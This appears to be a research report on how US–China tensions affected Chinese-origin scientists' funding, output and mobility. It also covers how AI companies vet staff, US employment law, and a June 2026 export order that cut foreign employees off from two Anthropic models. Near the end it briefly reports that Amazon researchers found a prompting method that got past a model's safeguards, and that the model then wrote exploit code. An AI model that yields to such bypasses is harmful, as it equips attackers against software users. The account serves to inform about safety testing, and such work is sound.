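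The data cover grants won, not applications, so the drop could reflect scientists' fear of applying or harsher reviewers. Many Chinese-origin professors with federal grants did wish to avoid applying again. Stanford SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science* describes a 2026 experiment in which Alexander Furnas, Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and Dashun Wang asked people to judge a proposed research collaboration with either China or Germany. Among 1,249 US policymakers and foreign policy experts, 28 percent unconditionally supported the Chinese version, compared with 68 percent for the German version.

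The gap was smaller among scientists, but it existed even among those who had worked with China and among Asian Americans. Scientists review most grant applications, so some of the missing money may reflect reviewers' decisions rather than applicants'. Money lost that way would not be evidence of a chilling effect, because the applicant gave nothing up. However, the experiment tested opinions of a planned collaboration, and reviewers may not hold a finished one against an applicant.

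Many scientists responded by changing what they worked on. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing the journals cited in each scientist's new papers with those cited in their older ones. They give the example of Gang Chen, an MIT professor who moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics after being prosecuted in a case that was later dropped. The shift was visible even in papers that scientists published before winning their next grant, so new funding alone does not explain it.

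On average, scientists who changed topic lost less federal funding than those who did not. This was not true of Asian scientists, junior scientists or people in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology and electronics. In the sensitive fields, those who changed topic lost even more than those who stayed. A change of topic is easy to overlook because the scientist remains in the country, keeps the same job and may publish as much as before. If fear caused the change, it is still a chilling effect, and it reduces research in the subjects that the government considers most important.

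### The effect on researchers in China

Aghion and colleagues found losses among researchers in China roughly as large per person as those Jia found among American scientists. Those who had relied on American co-authors replaced them with people from other countries, but the replacements were less widely cited. An earlier version, *Does Chinese research hinge on US co-authors?* (2023), also found that these researchers moved towards more basic research.

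China probably lost more in total than the United States. In 2018, 146,000 Chinese researchers were working with Americans, while 99,000 American researchers were working with Chinese colleagues. China's output kept rising, but the team estimates that the country would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 without the restrictions, instead of 60,000.

These estimates have changed between versions. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?*, put the loss of citations at 13 percent, more than double the current figure. Flynn's estimates grew. Economania's *Science Under Strain* (2025), a blog post that seems to describe an earlier draft, reports a 2 to 6 percent fall in output and a 7 percent rise in the chance that a scientist stops publishing. Both teams found a loss every time, but its size depends on whom they compared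 and how, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Did the harm begin before the China Initiative?

Flynn and colleagues argue that perceived hostility caused much of the damage and that formal policy alone can't explain it. Timing is a large part of their case. The China Initiative and the State Department's shorter visas for some Chinese students both began in 2018, but the team's figures for enrolment and output started to diverge in 2016. Visa refusals don't explain the early drop, because the refusal rate for Chinese students didn't jump in 2016 compared with the rate for other foreign students. They conclude that the rhetoric of that year's presidential campaign, and the public mood that followed, changed people's behaviour before the policies did.

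One weakness of the argument is that enforcement began before 2018. Flynn's appendix shows that many of the cases later grouped under the China Initiative date from earlier years, and prosecutors wrongly accused the physicist Xiaoxing Xi in 2015. A student who was nervous in 2016 could have been reacting to real arrests.

The decline may also have started too early to fit the team's explanation. Students who entered a US doctoral programme in autumn 2016 had mostly applied around the end of 2015, before Donald Trump won his party's nomination, and papers published in 2016 largely reported work from earlier years. If the 2016 drop is real, something besides the election was probably widening the gap between the groups. For example, other English-speaking countries may have been recruiting Chinese students more actively. The drop grew after 2016, reaching five points for enrolment in 2018,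 and the later years fit the team's explanation better.

Comparing states gives stronger evidence that the political climate matters. The whole national decline came from Republican-leaning states, where the chance that an ethnically Chinese student would enrol fell by about 3.5 percentage points relative to other students. There was no such fall in Democratic-leaning states. Federal prosecutors and visa officers worked under the same rules in every state, so federal policy alone would not produce this pattern.

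The team also obtained application figures from two universities. Applications from Chinese nationals fell by nearly a third, relative to other applications, at the one in a Republican-leaning state, but did not fall at the other. These figures reflect students' choices before any university or visa officer can turn them down. Two universities are a very small sample, though, and the states differ in more than politics. For example, students may have become choosier about a university's reputation, and many of the most famous universities are in Democratic-leaning states.

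### Did it reach people with no ties to China?

Flynn and colleagues examined people without ties to China to see whether the harm extended beyond the scientists with Chinese appointments and partners whom investigators might have targeted. Ethnically Chinese students who had never studied in China became 2.3 percentage points less likely to enrol in the United States, compared with 3.9 points for those who had. Among US-based researchers, output fell by about 8 or 9 percent whether or not they had links to China.

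The team counted a researcher as having "no ties" if publication records showed no Chinese co-author, Chinese grant, Chinese address or citation of research from China. Someone who grew up in Beijing, has parents there and published only from American addresses could easily fall into this group.

To approximate people born in the United States, the team looked at researchers with a Chinese surname and a non-Chinese first name. Their output also fell, by about 5.5 percent when the team used its longest list of Chinese first names. With the shortest list, which left more people with rare Chinese first names in the group, the fall was nearly 8 percent. The effect was therefore smaller when the group included fewer probable immigrants. Some immigrants also use English first names, so even the 5.5 percent figure may be too high for Chinese Americans born in the country.

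One result from Jia's study conflicts with Flynn's. Among life scientists who had not worked with China, those with Asian surnames gained roughly 9 percent in citations after 2018 relative to those without. If suspicion had fallen on everyone with a Chinese name, this group should have lost ground. The conflict may be partly a matter of definition. The earlier working paper, Jia, Roberts and colleagues' *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (2022), explains that the surname method can't be used to distinguish Chinese names from Korean or Indian ones. The two studies also use different measures and dates. Still, the conflict is a reason not to treat the effect on people without ties to China as settled.

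Jia found a similar pattern among scientists who had worked with China. Asian and non-Asian scientists lost about the same share of their citations overall, but Asian scientists lost about 7 percentage points more on NIH-funded papers and much more on papers with Chinese funding. Li and colleagues also found that both groups lost funding. Past collaboration harmed scientists of any ancestry, and the additional harm to Asian scientists occurred mainly where government money was involved.

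Citation habits are a less direct sign of fear. American research teams in general cited Chinese papers as often after 2016 as before. But among teams with at least one ethnically Chinese author, the share of citations going to Chinese papers fell by 0.65 percentage points relative to similar teams in Britain, from an average of about 2.6 percent. Flynn and colleagues suggest that these authors wanted to avoid signalling a connection to China. This is plausible because the Chinese research was no less useful to them than to their colleagues. However, a team that has lost touch with its Chinese partners may just hear less about their work.

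Tensions could also reduce a professor's output in ways that don't involve fear. Ethnically Chinese professors often recruit Chinese doctoral students, and Flynn and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of such students could explain part of the decline. Jia's team interviewed 12 scientists, about half of them of Chinese heritage, and heard of three causes: lost NIH funding, fewer students and collaborators from China, and reluctance to start anything new with Chinese institutions. Two of the scientists had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of them had nearly closed their laboratory. Several relied on equipment in China that they could no longer use. Only the reluctance is a chilling effect in the strict sense, and no study has measured how much of the lost output it explains.

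### Would ending a programme undo the harm?

Three of the four teams date the shock to the second half of 2018 but give different causes. Jia and colleagues attribute it to the NIH inquiries, and Li and colleagues to tensions they date from the launch of the China Initiative. Aghion and colleagues use "China Initiative" as a label for all the restrictions of that year. The NIH director's letter and the launch of the Initiative were only ten weeks apart, too close for annual publication data to separate their effects, so none of these studies shows the effect of the China Initiative alone.

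Jia and colleagues found larger losses in fields that depended more on NIH money, which is some evidence that the NIH inquiries contributed. However, the losses were more closely related to how much a field worked with China than to its dependence on NIH money. Scientists at universities where the press had reported investigations did no worse than those elsewhere, so scientists seem to have reacted to the national news rather than to events on their own campus.

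The end of the China Initiative in February 2022 therefore probably didn't reverse much of the damage. NIH continued its inquiries, and most of the scientists Jia's team interviewed expected the tensions to last. If the climate in particular states keeps students away, a federal decision won't bring them back. Flynn and colleagues mention a 2023 Florida law that halted the recruitment of Chinese students there. China's government has also contributed to the tensions, which Britta Glennon, one of Flynn's co-authors, described to Knowledge at Wharton as "very much mutual".

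Some of the losses are permanent. A student who began a doctorate in Toronto in 2018 has probably finished it and may have settled there. A scientist who gave up a line of research in 2019 has lost years of progress on it.

Nobody has yet shown whether conditions improved after 2022. Flynn's data stop in 2019, and Jia's and Aghion's in 2021. Li's continue to 2023, but the 17.5 percent figure is an average for the whole period since 2019 and could hide a recovery. Changing the rules could still help. Clearer disclosure forms, with a reliable way to correct errors, would address professors' fear of liability for mistakes, though they would do less to reassure students in China who have heard that they are no longer welcome in the United States.

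### From universities to AI companies

Suzan Sim and A-Sung Hong's *National Conflict and High-Skilled Immigrants' Workplace Efforts* (2025) found that US–China tensions increased the effort that highly skilled Chinese immigrants put into their jobs at American companies, contrary to a simple theory in which fear lowers output. This account of the finding relies on a summary by Flynn and colleagues.

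Fear could still explain the higher output. An employee whose visa depends on the job, or who thinks that managers doubt her loyalty, has good reason to work harder. A company would then see higher output from staff who felt less secure, and might conclude that its rules did no harm. Extra effort also doesn't show whether people are avoiding sensitive projects or would leave for a good offer. But the result does mean that Flynn's 8 to 11 percent figure for university laboratories can't be applied directly to companies.

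The findings on funding don't apply to AI companies either, because these companies pay for their own research. A professor who loses federal money may even become easier for them to hire.

The results on students are more relevant, because AI companies recruit from the same doctoral programmes. Students who stayed away between 2016 and 2019 would have been looking for jobs from about 2021 on. But Flynn's estimate of 5,760 students covers all of science and engineering, and only some of them would have gone into AI. The study also found no decline up to 2019 in Democratic-leaning states, where Stanford, Berkeley and MIT train many AI researchers. AI companies may therefore have lost fairly few recruits this way in those years.

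Flynn's finding on first jobs is the closest to the companies' situation because it covers every kind of employer. But the sample comes from a website for academics, so it probably includes relatively few people who went straight into industry.

Computer scientists may also have been more exposed than the average scientist. Jia and colleagues found larger losses in fields that worked more with China. In the data for their 2022 paper, US–China collaborations made up 9.2 percent of papers in information and computing sciences, compared with 4.5 percent in immunology and 2.2 percent in clinical sciences. Li and colleagues found that the scientists who stopped publishing were concentrated in fields of strategic competition, including engineering and computing.

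The most worrying possibility for safety evaluation is that evaluators will change topics. A Chinese-origin researcher at an AI company who wants to stay out of trouble can move from testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks or pathogens to work that raises no questions about export law, such as making the model more polite. Her employer would keep her, but the safety team would lose an evaluator. University scientists made similar moves after 2018, but neither the four teams nor Sim and Hong measured whether evaluators do the same.

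## How AI companies screen and treat Chinese-origin staff

AI companies publish little about how they screen their staff, so much of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. These people describe closer vetting and much tighter limits on access to information. None of them mentions a company rule based on citizenship or birthplace. Unequal treatment is still possible, because managers and security staff use their own judgement in applying the rules.

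### Closer screening and closed projects

In June 2024 the newspaper reported that Google and OpenAI had begun screening employees and applicants more closely out of concern about Chinese espionage. Its sources were people who worked directly with the companies, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* (2024). The fear was that foreign governments would use compromised workers to get at trade secrets and company data. The venture capital firm Sequoia had also encouraged some of the companies it backed to increase vetting. PYMNTS does not describe the checks, which could have ranged from confirming an applicant's degrees to asking about relatives in China.

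H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser who has since advised technology companies on espionage, called the Chinese threat "absolutely real". Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, said that "our enemies are ancient cultures fighting for their survival". The newspaper also noted concern about rising xenophobia at American technology companies, which employ many people of Asian ancestry. Remarks like Karp's make that concern understandable, because treating a culture as the enemy leaves a Chinese-origin engineer no way to clear herself, even if she can show that she has no business in China.

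OpenAI went further in 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarises Financial Times reporting, describes a system called "tenting". Only employees admitted to a project may see its code and data or discuss it with the team. OpenAI had used tenting for its o1 model the year before. It also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas, disconnected some systems from outside networks, and vetted staff more thoroughly.

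OpenAI reportedly sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. It suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. But distillation doesn't require an insider, since anyone with an account can collect a model's answers. Tenting and fingerprint scans instead guard against employees copying code or passing on research ideas. DeepSeek's release may have made OpenAI more worried about Chinese competitors, but it was not evidence that OpenAI's Chinese-origin staff had done anything wrong.

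Tenting slowed everyone's work and made it harder for teams to cooperate. One person told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing", although the company later gave more people access to the particular things they needed.

The system denies everyone access until someone grants it, so in principle it treats an engineer from Ohio and one from Shanghai alike. That could be an improvement for Chinese-origin staff, who would otherwise have to guess which colleagues regard them as a risk. However, a cautious manager can still deny access to a person with a Chinese name without recording a reason. OpenAI could check for this by comparing how often similarly qualified employees of Chinese and other origins get access, but outsiders can't.

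*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late 2026 OpenAI had hired from the CIA, and Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Aristedes Mahairas, a former FBI official, has run OpenAI's corporate security since August 2025. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

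Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risks. OpenAI said it treats the protection of its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". Neither statement includes the company's criteria for judging people.

In the document it filed with regulators before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic said that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more of them. It also warned that governments and competitors could put pressure on employees after they joined. A nationality-based rule would do little to stop applicants with false identities, since someone with forged papers can claim to be American. The risk of pressure is more relevant to Chinese-origin staff, many of whom have relatives in China. It also explains why companies monitor people they have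 already vetted.

Screening aimed at Chinese-origin staff would miss threats from other employees. In October 2026, federal agents arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in a conference room (Tucker 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*).

| Measure | Who is affected | Where the account comes from | Does it turn on nationality? |
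|---|---|---|---|
| Closer screening at Google and OpenAI, 2024 | Staff and applicants | Unnamed sources, summarised by PYMNTS | Criteria not public |
| Tenting at OpenAI, 2025 | Everyone outside a project | Unnamed sources, summarised by SiliconANGLE | No |
| Meta's closed building, 2026 | Everyone outside the lab | Unnamed source, summarised by Constantin | No |
| Vetting and monitoring at Anthropic, 2026 | Staff | Company statement, reported by Constantin | Criteria not public |
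| Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled firms, 2025 | Customers | Company announcement | No, it turns on who owns the firm |

These companies have hired people from China, whatever their screening involves. Graduates of Chinese universities worked on OpenAI's GPT-5, and Meta recruited Chinese-born researchers for its Superintelligence Lab. But outsiders don't know how many qualified applicants the companies turned away, or whether Chinese-origin employees have the same access as their colleagues.

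### Rules for customers

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to firms under Chinese control, including foreign subsidiaries majority-owned by a Chinese company. The rule covers such a subsidiary in Singapore even if everyone who works there is Singaporean. Commentators sometimes mistake limits like this on a company's customers for limits on its staff, but a Chinese national living in San Francisco can apply for a job at Anthropic and use its models.

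In June 2026, Anthropic barred its foreign staff from two of its models to comply with the Commerce Department's short-lived order. This is the one widely reported case of a leading AI company cutting off employees' access because they were foreign.

Still, employees read what their company tells the public about its customers, and some of them take it personally.

### Why Yao Shunyu left Anthropic

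Yao Shunyu, a physicist, joined Anthropic in October 2024 after a research post at Berkeley and worked on its Claude models. He resigned on 19 September 2025 and joined Google DeepMind ten days later. He explained the move on his website in *My infant year as an AI researcher* (Yao, 2025).

He attributed about 40 percent of his decision to Anthropic's public position on China. "I strongly disagree with the anti-china statements Anthropic has made," he wrote, objecting in particular to a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". He believed most people at Anthropic would also disagree with that description, but he saw no way to stay. He called the other 60 percent "more complicated" and said he couldn't explain it because most of it involved internal information. He also wanted experience at more than one company, and he still recommended Anthropic to physicists moving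 into AI.

Yao objected to what Anthropic said about China. He doesn't say that the company vetted him unfairly, kept him off a project or made him afraid, and nothing in his account suggests a chilling effect. His account is evidence that a company can lose a skilled researcher through its choice of words. Anthropic could have refused to serve Chinese-controlled firms without using language he found insulting, and he might then have had one less reason to leave.

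It's impossible to say whether he would have stayed. The percentages are his own rough summary, and the undisclosed reasons might have been enough to make him leave. They could include anything from a disagreement about research to how the company treated its Chinese-origin staff.

His remark about his colleagues is also only an impression. If he was right, the people he worked with every day did not share the attitude he objected to, but their goodwill did not keep him from leaving. Better relations within a team may therefore not make up for what the chief executive or the press office says.

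He went on working for a US company, and Google gained a researcher with a year's experience of training one of the world's best models. His move would appear as a loss for Anthropic in a count of moves between employers, but it would not appear in a count of moves to China. Employees can make this choice only while other companies take a softer line. If every leading company used the same language, or if the government imposed the same restrictions on all of them, someone in his position would have to accept it, leave the field or leave the country.

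One case can't show how common such departures are. Few people publish their reasons for resigning, and those who do may be angrier than most or more confident of finding another job. Yao worked on making models more capable, and nothing in his post is about safety evaluation.

### The senators' letters

In April 2026 two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, asked nine companies how many Chinese nationals they employed. Their letter went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and two start-ups, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) includes the letter's standard text. Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, which gives the request weight.

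The senators asked nine sets of questions, and three of them bear directly on staff:

- How does the company vet employees, detect insider threats and monitor people with privileged access?
- How many Chinese nationals does it employ, how many of them have direct or indirect access to model weights or "weight-adjacent assets", and how has that number changed?
- Which roles, if any, does it consider too sensitive for Chinese nationals to hold?

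The senators also asked how many people of any nationality had such access. With both figures, they could calculate what share of those people were Chinese nationals, which no company publishes. But the nine companies' answers might not be comparable, because the letter doesn't define "weight-adjacent assets". One company could count a safety evaluator who tests an unreleased model but can't copy it, and another might not.

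The senators asked the companies to count Chinese nationals, but the evidence they cite concerns a different group. They cite an April 2025 report that found that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese as a matter of policy, and that people with family or money in mainland China are especially vulnerable to pressure. The count would leave out a US citizen with parents in Nanjing, who fits that description, while including a Chinese national whose close relatives all live in California.

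The question about closed roles is also awkward to answer. A company may look careless to the senators if it says it has none, but listing some may amount to admitting discrimination, depending on whom the company excludes and whether the government required the exclusion.

The letter on Banks's website sets a reply deadline of 26 May 2026, while Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* gives it as 20 May. None of the nine companies appears to have published its answers. They may have replied privately, since Axios reported that Congress was also holding classified briefings with leading AI companies at the time.

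The request could affect staff even if no replies are published. A company that expects to report each year how many Chinese nationals have access to its weights has a reason to keep that number low, and it can do so by never promoting Chinese nationals into roles with access. The senators did not ask for this, and they asked what help the companies needed from the government. But they did not ask for figures that would show whether a company was excluding people unnecessarily.

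### What employment law allows

US law generally forbids private companies from rejecting someone for being of Chinese origin. Whether they may reject someone for being a Chinese national depends mostly on that person's immigration status.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating by race or national origin. It covers hiring, firing, pay, promotion and assignments, and it protects foreign citizens working in the United States as well as Americans. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court made it easier to sue over a transfer by ruling that the employee must show some harm to the terms of the job, but that the harm need not be significant. If a company moves an AI researcher off a sensitive project because she was born in Beijing, she could therefore have a case even if her salary stays the same.

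In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that refusing to hire non-citizens is not in itself national-origin discrimination. It becomes unlawful under Title VII if the purpose or effect is to exclude people of a particular origin. A company that hires no foreigners on work visas faces fairly little risk under this statute, but the risk is much greater if it hires French and Indian visa holders and rejects Chinese ones, because that rule singles out one country.

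The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers with at least four employees from discriminating by citizenship status when they recruit, hire or fire. It protects US citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents, but not people on temporary work visas. Export law excludes nearly the same group from its definition of a foreign person, and the export regulations take their definition of a "protected individual" from the Act. An employer therefore can't normally use the deemed-export rule as a reason to reject a green-card holder.

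| Applicant | Foreign person under export law? | Protected from citizenship-status discrimination by the Immigration and Nationality Act? | Protected from national-origin discrimination by Title VII? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen born in Beijing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese national with a green card | No | Usually; some who delay applying for citizenship lose protection | Yes |
| Chinese national on a work visa | Yes | No | Yes |

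Both statutes make exceptions for national security, but only when the government has imposed a requirement. Under Title VII, an employer may reject someone who has not met a security requirement that a federal statute or executive order sets for the job. A security clearance is the usual example. The Immigration and Nationality Act allows an employer to discriminate by citizenship status if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A company's own belief that Chinese nationals are a security risk does not satisfy either exception.

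The Justice Department applied this reasoning to export controls in guidance for employers in April 2023. It said that the export rules neither require nor allow companies to limit jobs to US citizens. A company may ask about citizenship or immigration status to find out whether it needs an export licence, but it should keep those questions separate from the work-permission check that every US employer makes on new employees.

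That month the department announced a settlement with General Motors, which had combined the two checks. The company had required permanent residents to show a valid foreign passport before they could start work, even though their green cards meant they needed no export licence. General Motors agreed to pay a civil penalty of $365,000, a small sum for a company of its size, and to train its staff, change its policies and separate the two checks. An AI company that demanded passports from green-card holders to count its Chinese nationals for Congress would risk making the same mistake.

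The department has since become less keen to bring such cases. In August 2023 it sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had wrongly cited export law to discourage refugees and people with asylum from applying. In February 2025, under the Trump administration, it moved to drop the case. The statute hasn't changed, but a company may now think it safer to be too cautious about foreigners than too trusting.

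Enforcement also depends on people knowing why they lost out. Companies rarely explain a rejection, and a rejected applicant has only 180 days to file a charge under the Immigration and Nationality Act. The Act doesn't cover assignments within a company, so an employee who can't get into a closed project would have to rely on Title VII. She might hesitate to complain if her visa depended on the employer. The number of formal complaints would therefore be a poor guide to how often companies treat Chinese-origin staff unfairly.

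### California's law on background reports

Employers that want to judge people by their conduct and connections face a different obstacle in California, where most leading AI companies have their headquarters. The state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act governs reports that outside firms compile on job applicants and employees. According to Just Security, the employer must disclose in writing what the inquiry covers, get the person's written permission and offer them a copy of the report.

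Giving the candidate the report causes little trouble in an ordinary background check. It is harder when the investigator is trying to find out whether a foreign intelligence service has approached someone, because the report might reveal how the investigator knows, and a real spy who read it would learn what to hide. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all. He said a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the candidate.

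If a company can't quietly find out whether an applicant has troubling ties, it may be tempted to avoid everyone who seems likely to have them. Avoiding people because of their origin is illegal, but it leaves less evidence than a written report.

The Just Security article proposes two remedies. A June 2026 presidential memorandum offers AI companies government help with vetting, so federal agencies could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the California rules for only a small set of sensitive AI jobs.

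Either remedy would weaken the protection that matters most to an innocent employee, the right to a copy of the report. With a copy, she can point out that the report has confused her with another person of the same name, a real danger with common Chinese names, or has mistaken an ordinary visiting lectureship for a government post. The physicist Xiaoxing Xi could expose the investigators' mistakes only because they charged him. An employee who loses access on a secret recommendation would have no such chance to expose mistakes, much like the professors who resigned during the NIH inquiries.

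As a compromise, the government could withhold its sources but tell the employee the substance of the concern, and let her respond to it in front of someone who had not made the original recommendation. This would give a spy some warning, so it might not be suitable for the few employees who can copy model weights. For most other jobs, the risk seems acceptable.

### Profiling and the companies' case

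The companies have a serious argument for looking closely at their staff. The senators compare stealing model weights to stealing a finished product instead of a blueprint, since whoever has the weights can run the model. A single employee with the right access could steal them, and a company can't wait for proof of guilt before deciding whom to trust with them. If Chinese intelligence officers do concentrate on people of Chinese descent, it would also be strange for a company to ignore that.

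Chinese-origin employees are more likely to be approached, but this does not mean that most of them will be, or that those who are will give in. The pressure comes from relatives, debts and business interests in China, which vary widely among people with the same passport. A company learns far more by asking about those ties than by looking at a birthplace, and it can ask the same questions of an employee from Ohio who has a Chinese business partner.

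Even well-designed questions will affect Chinese-origin staff more, because they are more likely to have family in China. Title VII can prohibit a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages one group, unless the employer shows that it is job-related and necessary for the business. A company could probably defend asking about foreign contacts when someone handles model weights, but it would struggle to defend asking someone who designs the website. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but employees can still bring them on their own.

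How a company uses the answers also affects its security. Suppose a former classmate in Shanghai offers an employee money for details of an unreleased model. The company needs to know, and she is probably the only person who can tell it. If colleagues have lost access after reporting similar approaches, she is likely to delete the message and keep quiet, and the classmate could then use her silence against her. A company that promised not to hold prompt reports against employees would lose little and would probably hear about more approaches.

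## What nationality limits do to AI safety evaluation

AI companies usually decide which of their employees may use their most powerful models. In June 2026, however, the US government barred Anthropic from letting its foreign staff use the company's two newest models, and the restriction lasted more than two weeks.

### The order of June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of approved organisations could use it, to defend software against attack. At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its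 own foreign employees in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

The order applied to foreigners of every nationality, not only Chinese nationals. A British engineer at Anthropic lost the right to use the models, while a colleague born in Beijing who had become a US citizen kept it. It is less clear whether the order covered green-card holders. Mayer Brown describes it as covering every "foreign person", a term that excludes green-card holders in export law, but Anthropic wrote of "foreign nationals", which in everyday use includes them.

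Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The immediate cause was that Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes. The model then identified several software weaknesses and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). None of these reasons concerned spying by Anthropic's staff.

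Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same evening, that a narrow way past the safeguards was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. It said no leading company could release a new model if the government applied that standard to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic later tested eight other models and found that all of them could reproduce the exploit from the Amazon report, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If that result is right, China's military intelligence services did not need Fable 5 for this particular task.

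Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in playing down the problem. But Reuters reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position. Anthropic also said that government testers who examined the old and new safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

### Why the order reached Anthropic's own staff

A way past Fable 5's safeguards is dangerous in the hands of outsiders who could not otherwise use the model's full abilities, but it adds little for employees who already work with less restricted versions. Anthropic's remedy, which also did not involve employees, was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Neither the company nor the Commerce Department has mentioned any new vetting of foreign staff as part of the settlement.

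The ban on foreign staff may have been a side effect of the law that Lutnick used. Under the deemed-export rule, a worldwide licence requirement also applies inside the company's own offices. One of the two legal powers he cited is meant for cases where technology might reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers at Mayer Brown say that using such grounds against every foreign person, whatever their country, is unprecedented.

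However, some officials may have wanted to restrict foreign staff all along. Just Security relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of US AI companies from the most advanced models. According to that report, industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order on AI that the president signed on 2 June. The report doesn't show how senior the officials were or how far the proposal had got. If it is accurate, companies had reason to doubt that the letter to Anthropic was just a drafting accident.

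On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the order's licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He did not change the rule for Fable 5. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. For the four days in between, Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5.

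The same thing could happen again, because Lutnick's letter of 26 June reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the original order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Export-control experts quoted by Reuters also questioned Commerce's authority, because customers use the models remotely.

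### What the order did to safety testing

Anthropic has not said how many of its safety staff lost access, which tests they had to stop, or whether US citizens took over their work. It also has not said whether its American employees kept using the two models internally after it shut them off for customers. The effect on safety testing can therefore only be inferred.

The timing probably kept the damage small. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. Most of the testing that could have delayed or changed the release was already over. Anthropic also built the new classifier and had government researchers test it before the controls ended, which would have been difficult if the order had severely disrupted its safety teams.

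The order came while Anthropic needed people to repair a safeguard. In the month before launch, the company had moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on those defences. Some of them were presumably foreign nationals, who could not lawfully run Fable 5 to check whether the repair worked. They could still write code or test older models.

An order issued a month earlier could have done much more harm, because evaluators would still have been testing an unreleased model. The company would then have had to postpone the launch or accept less testing, and competition would have pushed it towards the latter.

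The number of people affected is just as uncertain. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that many of Anthropic's employees were foreign nationals, but gave no figure. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman) reported that the government approved 219 people for H-1B visas at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Some will have since left or obtained green cards, and the figure excludes people on other visas. It also doesn't show the nationalities of the 219 or what work they did.

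Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, said the order would probably convince many Chinese-born researchers at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to return to China (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Some may have done so, but nobody has counted departures since June. A security executive quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* said a blunt restriction can "fracture teams" and slow software repairs. That applies directly to safety evaluation, where one person may write a test, another run it and a third judge the answers.

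Foreign staff had a further reason to worry in October, when Anthropic warned in its share-sale filing that its positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings, so the warning is not evidence that the government planned such actions, but an evaluator on a work visa would still notice it.

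### Testers who work for another government

The June order applied to foreign persons wherever they were, so as written, staff at Britain's AISI also needed a licence. Lutnick's partial exemption of 26 June may not have helped them, since Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations.

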